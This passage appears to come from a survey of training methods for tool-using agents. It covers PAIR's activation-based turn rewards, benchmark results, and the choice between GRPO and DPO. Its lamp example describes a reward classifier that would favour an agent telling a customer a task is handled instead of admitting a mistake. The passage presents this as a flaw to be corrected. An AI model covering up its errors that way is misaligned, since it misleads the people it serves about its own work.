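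*PAIR* (Kim, In et al., 2026) takes the score from the agent's own internal activity. One small classifier reads the hidden state, the vector the model has computed by the end of a turn, and estimates whether the turn is correct. This classifier was trained only on attempts without earlier errors, and it turned out to measure how well a turn fits the history. In the lamp example, once the agent has cancelled the coffee machine, admitting a mistake fits the history less well than telling the customer that the lamp is taken care of. Using this classifier as a reward would discourage the agent from repairing its errors. A second classifier therefore corrects the score using the model's attention, which shows what earlier text the model is drawing on and is less affected by previous errors.

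The table shows success rates, in percent over three seeds, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO and different rewards on two sets of tasks that require several tool calls.

| Reward | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 18.5 | 38.8 |
| Comparison of branches (Tree-GRPO) | 19.3 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini scores each step | 23.9 | 42.0 |
| PAIR | 24.9 | 45.0 |

PAIR's gain of about six points over rewarding the final outcome is roughly 2.5 standard errors on ToolBench and 1.6 on GTA, which has only 229 tasks. Its lead over the GPT-4o-mini judge could be chance, but PAIR avoids calling another model at every step. Part of the gain comes from rewarding a turn for scoring above the running average of its attempt, since using the plain score as the reward reached only 23.0 and 41.5 on the two benchmarks.

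GRPO with turn-level rewards resembles DPO with turn-level pairs because both learn from how much better one turn is than the alternatives. None of these reinforcement learning studies includes an agent trained on turn-level pairs, so it remains unclear which method uses that information better.

### Where preference training is used now

In the 2026 agent recipes covered earlier, preference training follows supervised fine-tuning and uses much less data. *Davinci-Tool*, for example, used about 26 demonstrations for every preference pair. *LiteCoder-Terminal* and *EvoCUA* follow the same order, since an agent has to write valid tool calls before its attempts are worth comparing.

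Online reinforcement learning can be used after SFT instead of preference learning, as in *LoopTool* and the command-line agents of Zhang, Makhija and colleagues. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute GRPO's popularity to its success with models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1. Online reinforcement learning suits tasks with a fast environment, a reliable automatic check and many problems.

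Preference training is easier to justify when one of these is missing. With recorded data and no live environment, as on Mind2Web, GRPO may have no reward to train on, but preference training can still pair an expert's turns with the model's own. When building or restoring the environment takes a lot of resources, researchers can collect a few hundred or thousand pairs once and reuse them while tuning the learning rate and $\beta$.

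Periodically refreshed DPO also suits slow environments. Suppose each attempt takes ten minutes, enough machines are available to run the attempts in parallel, and training lasts 300 updates. Waiting for new attempts takes 50 hours if they are collected for every update, but only half an hour if they are refreshed every 100 updates. This is the main argument for using periodically refreshed DPO with agents, though Lanchantin and colleagues tested it only on single responses. The advantage is smaller in practice than in this example because reinforcement learning can also reuse slightly old attempts by correcting for the change in probabilities.
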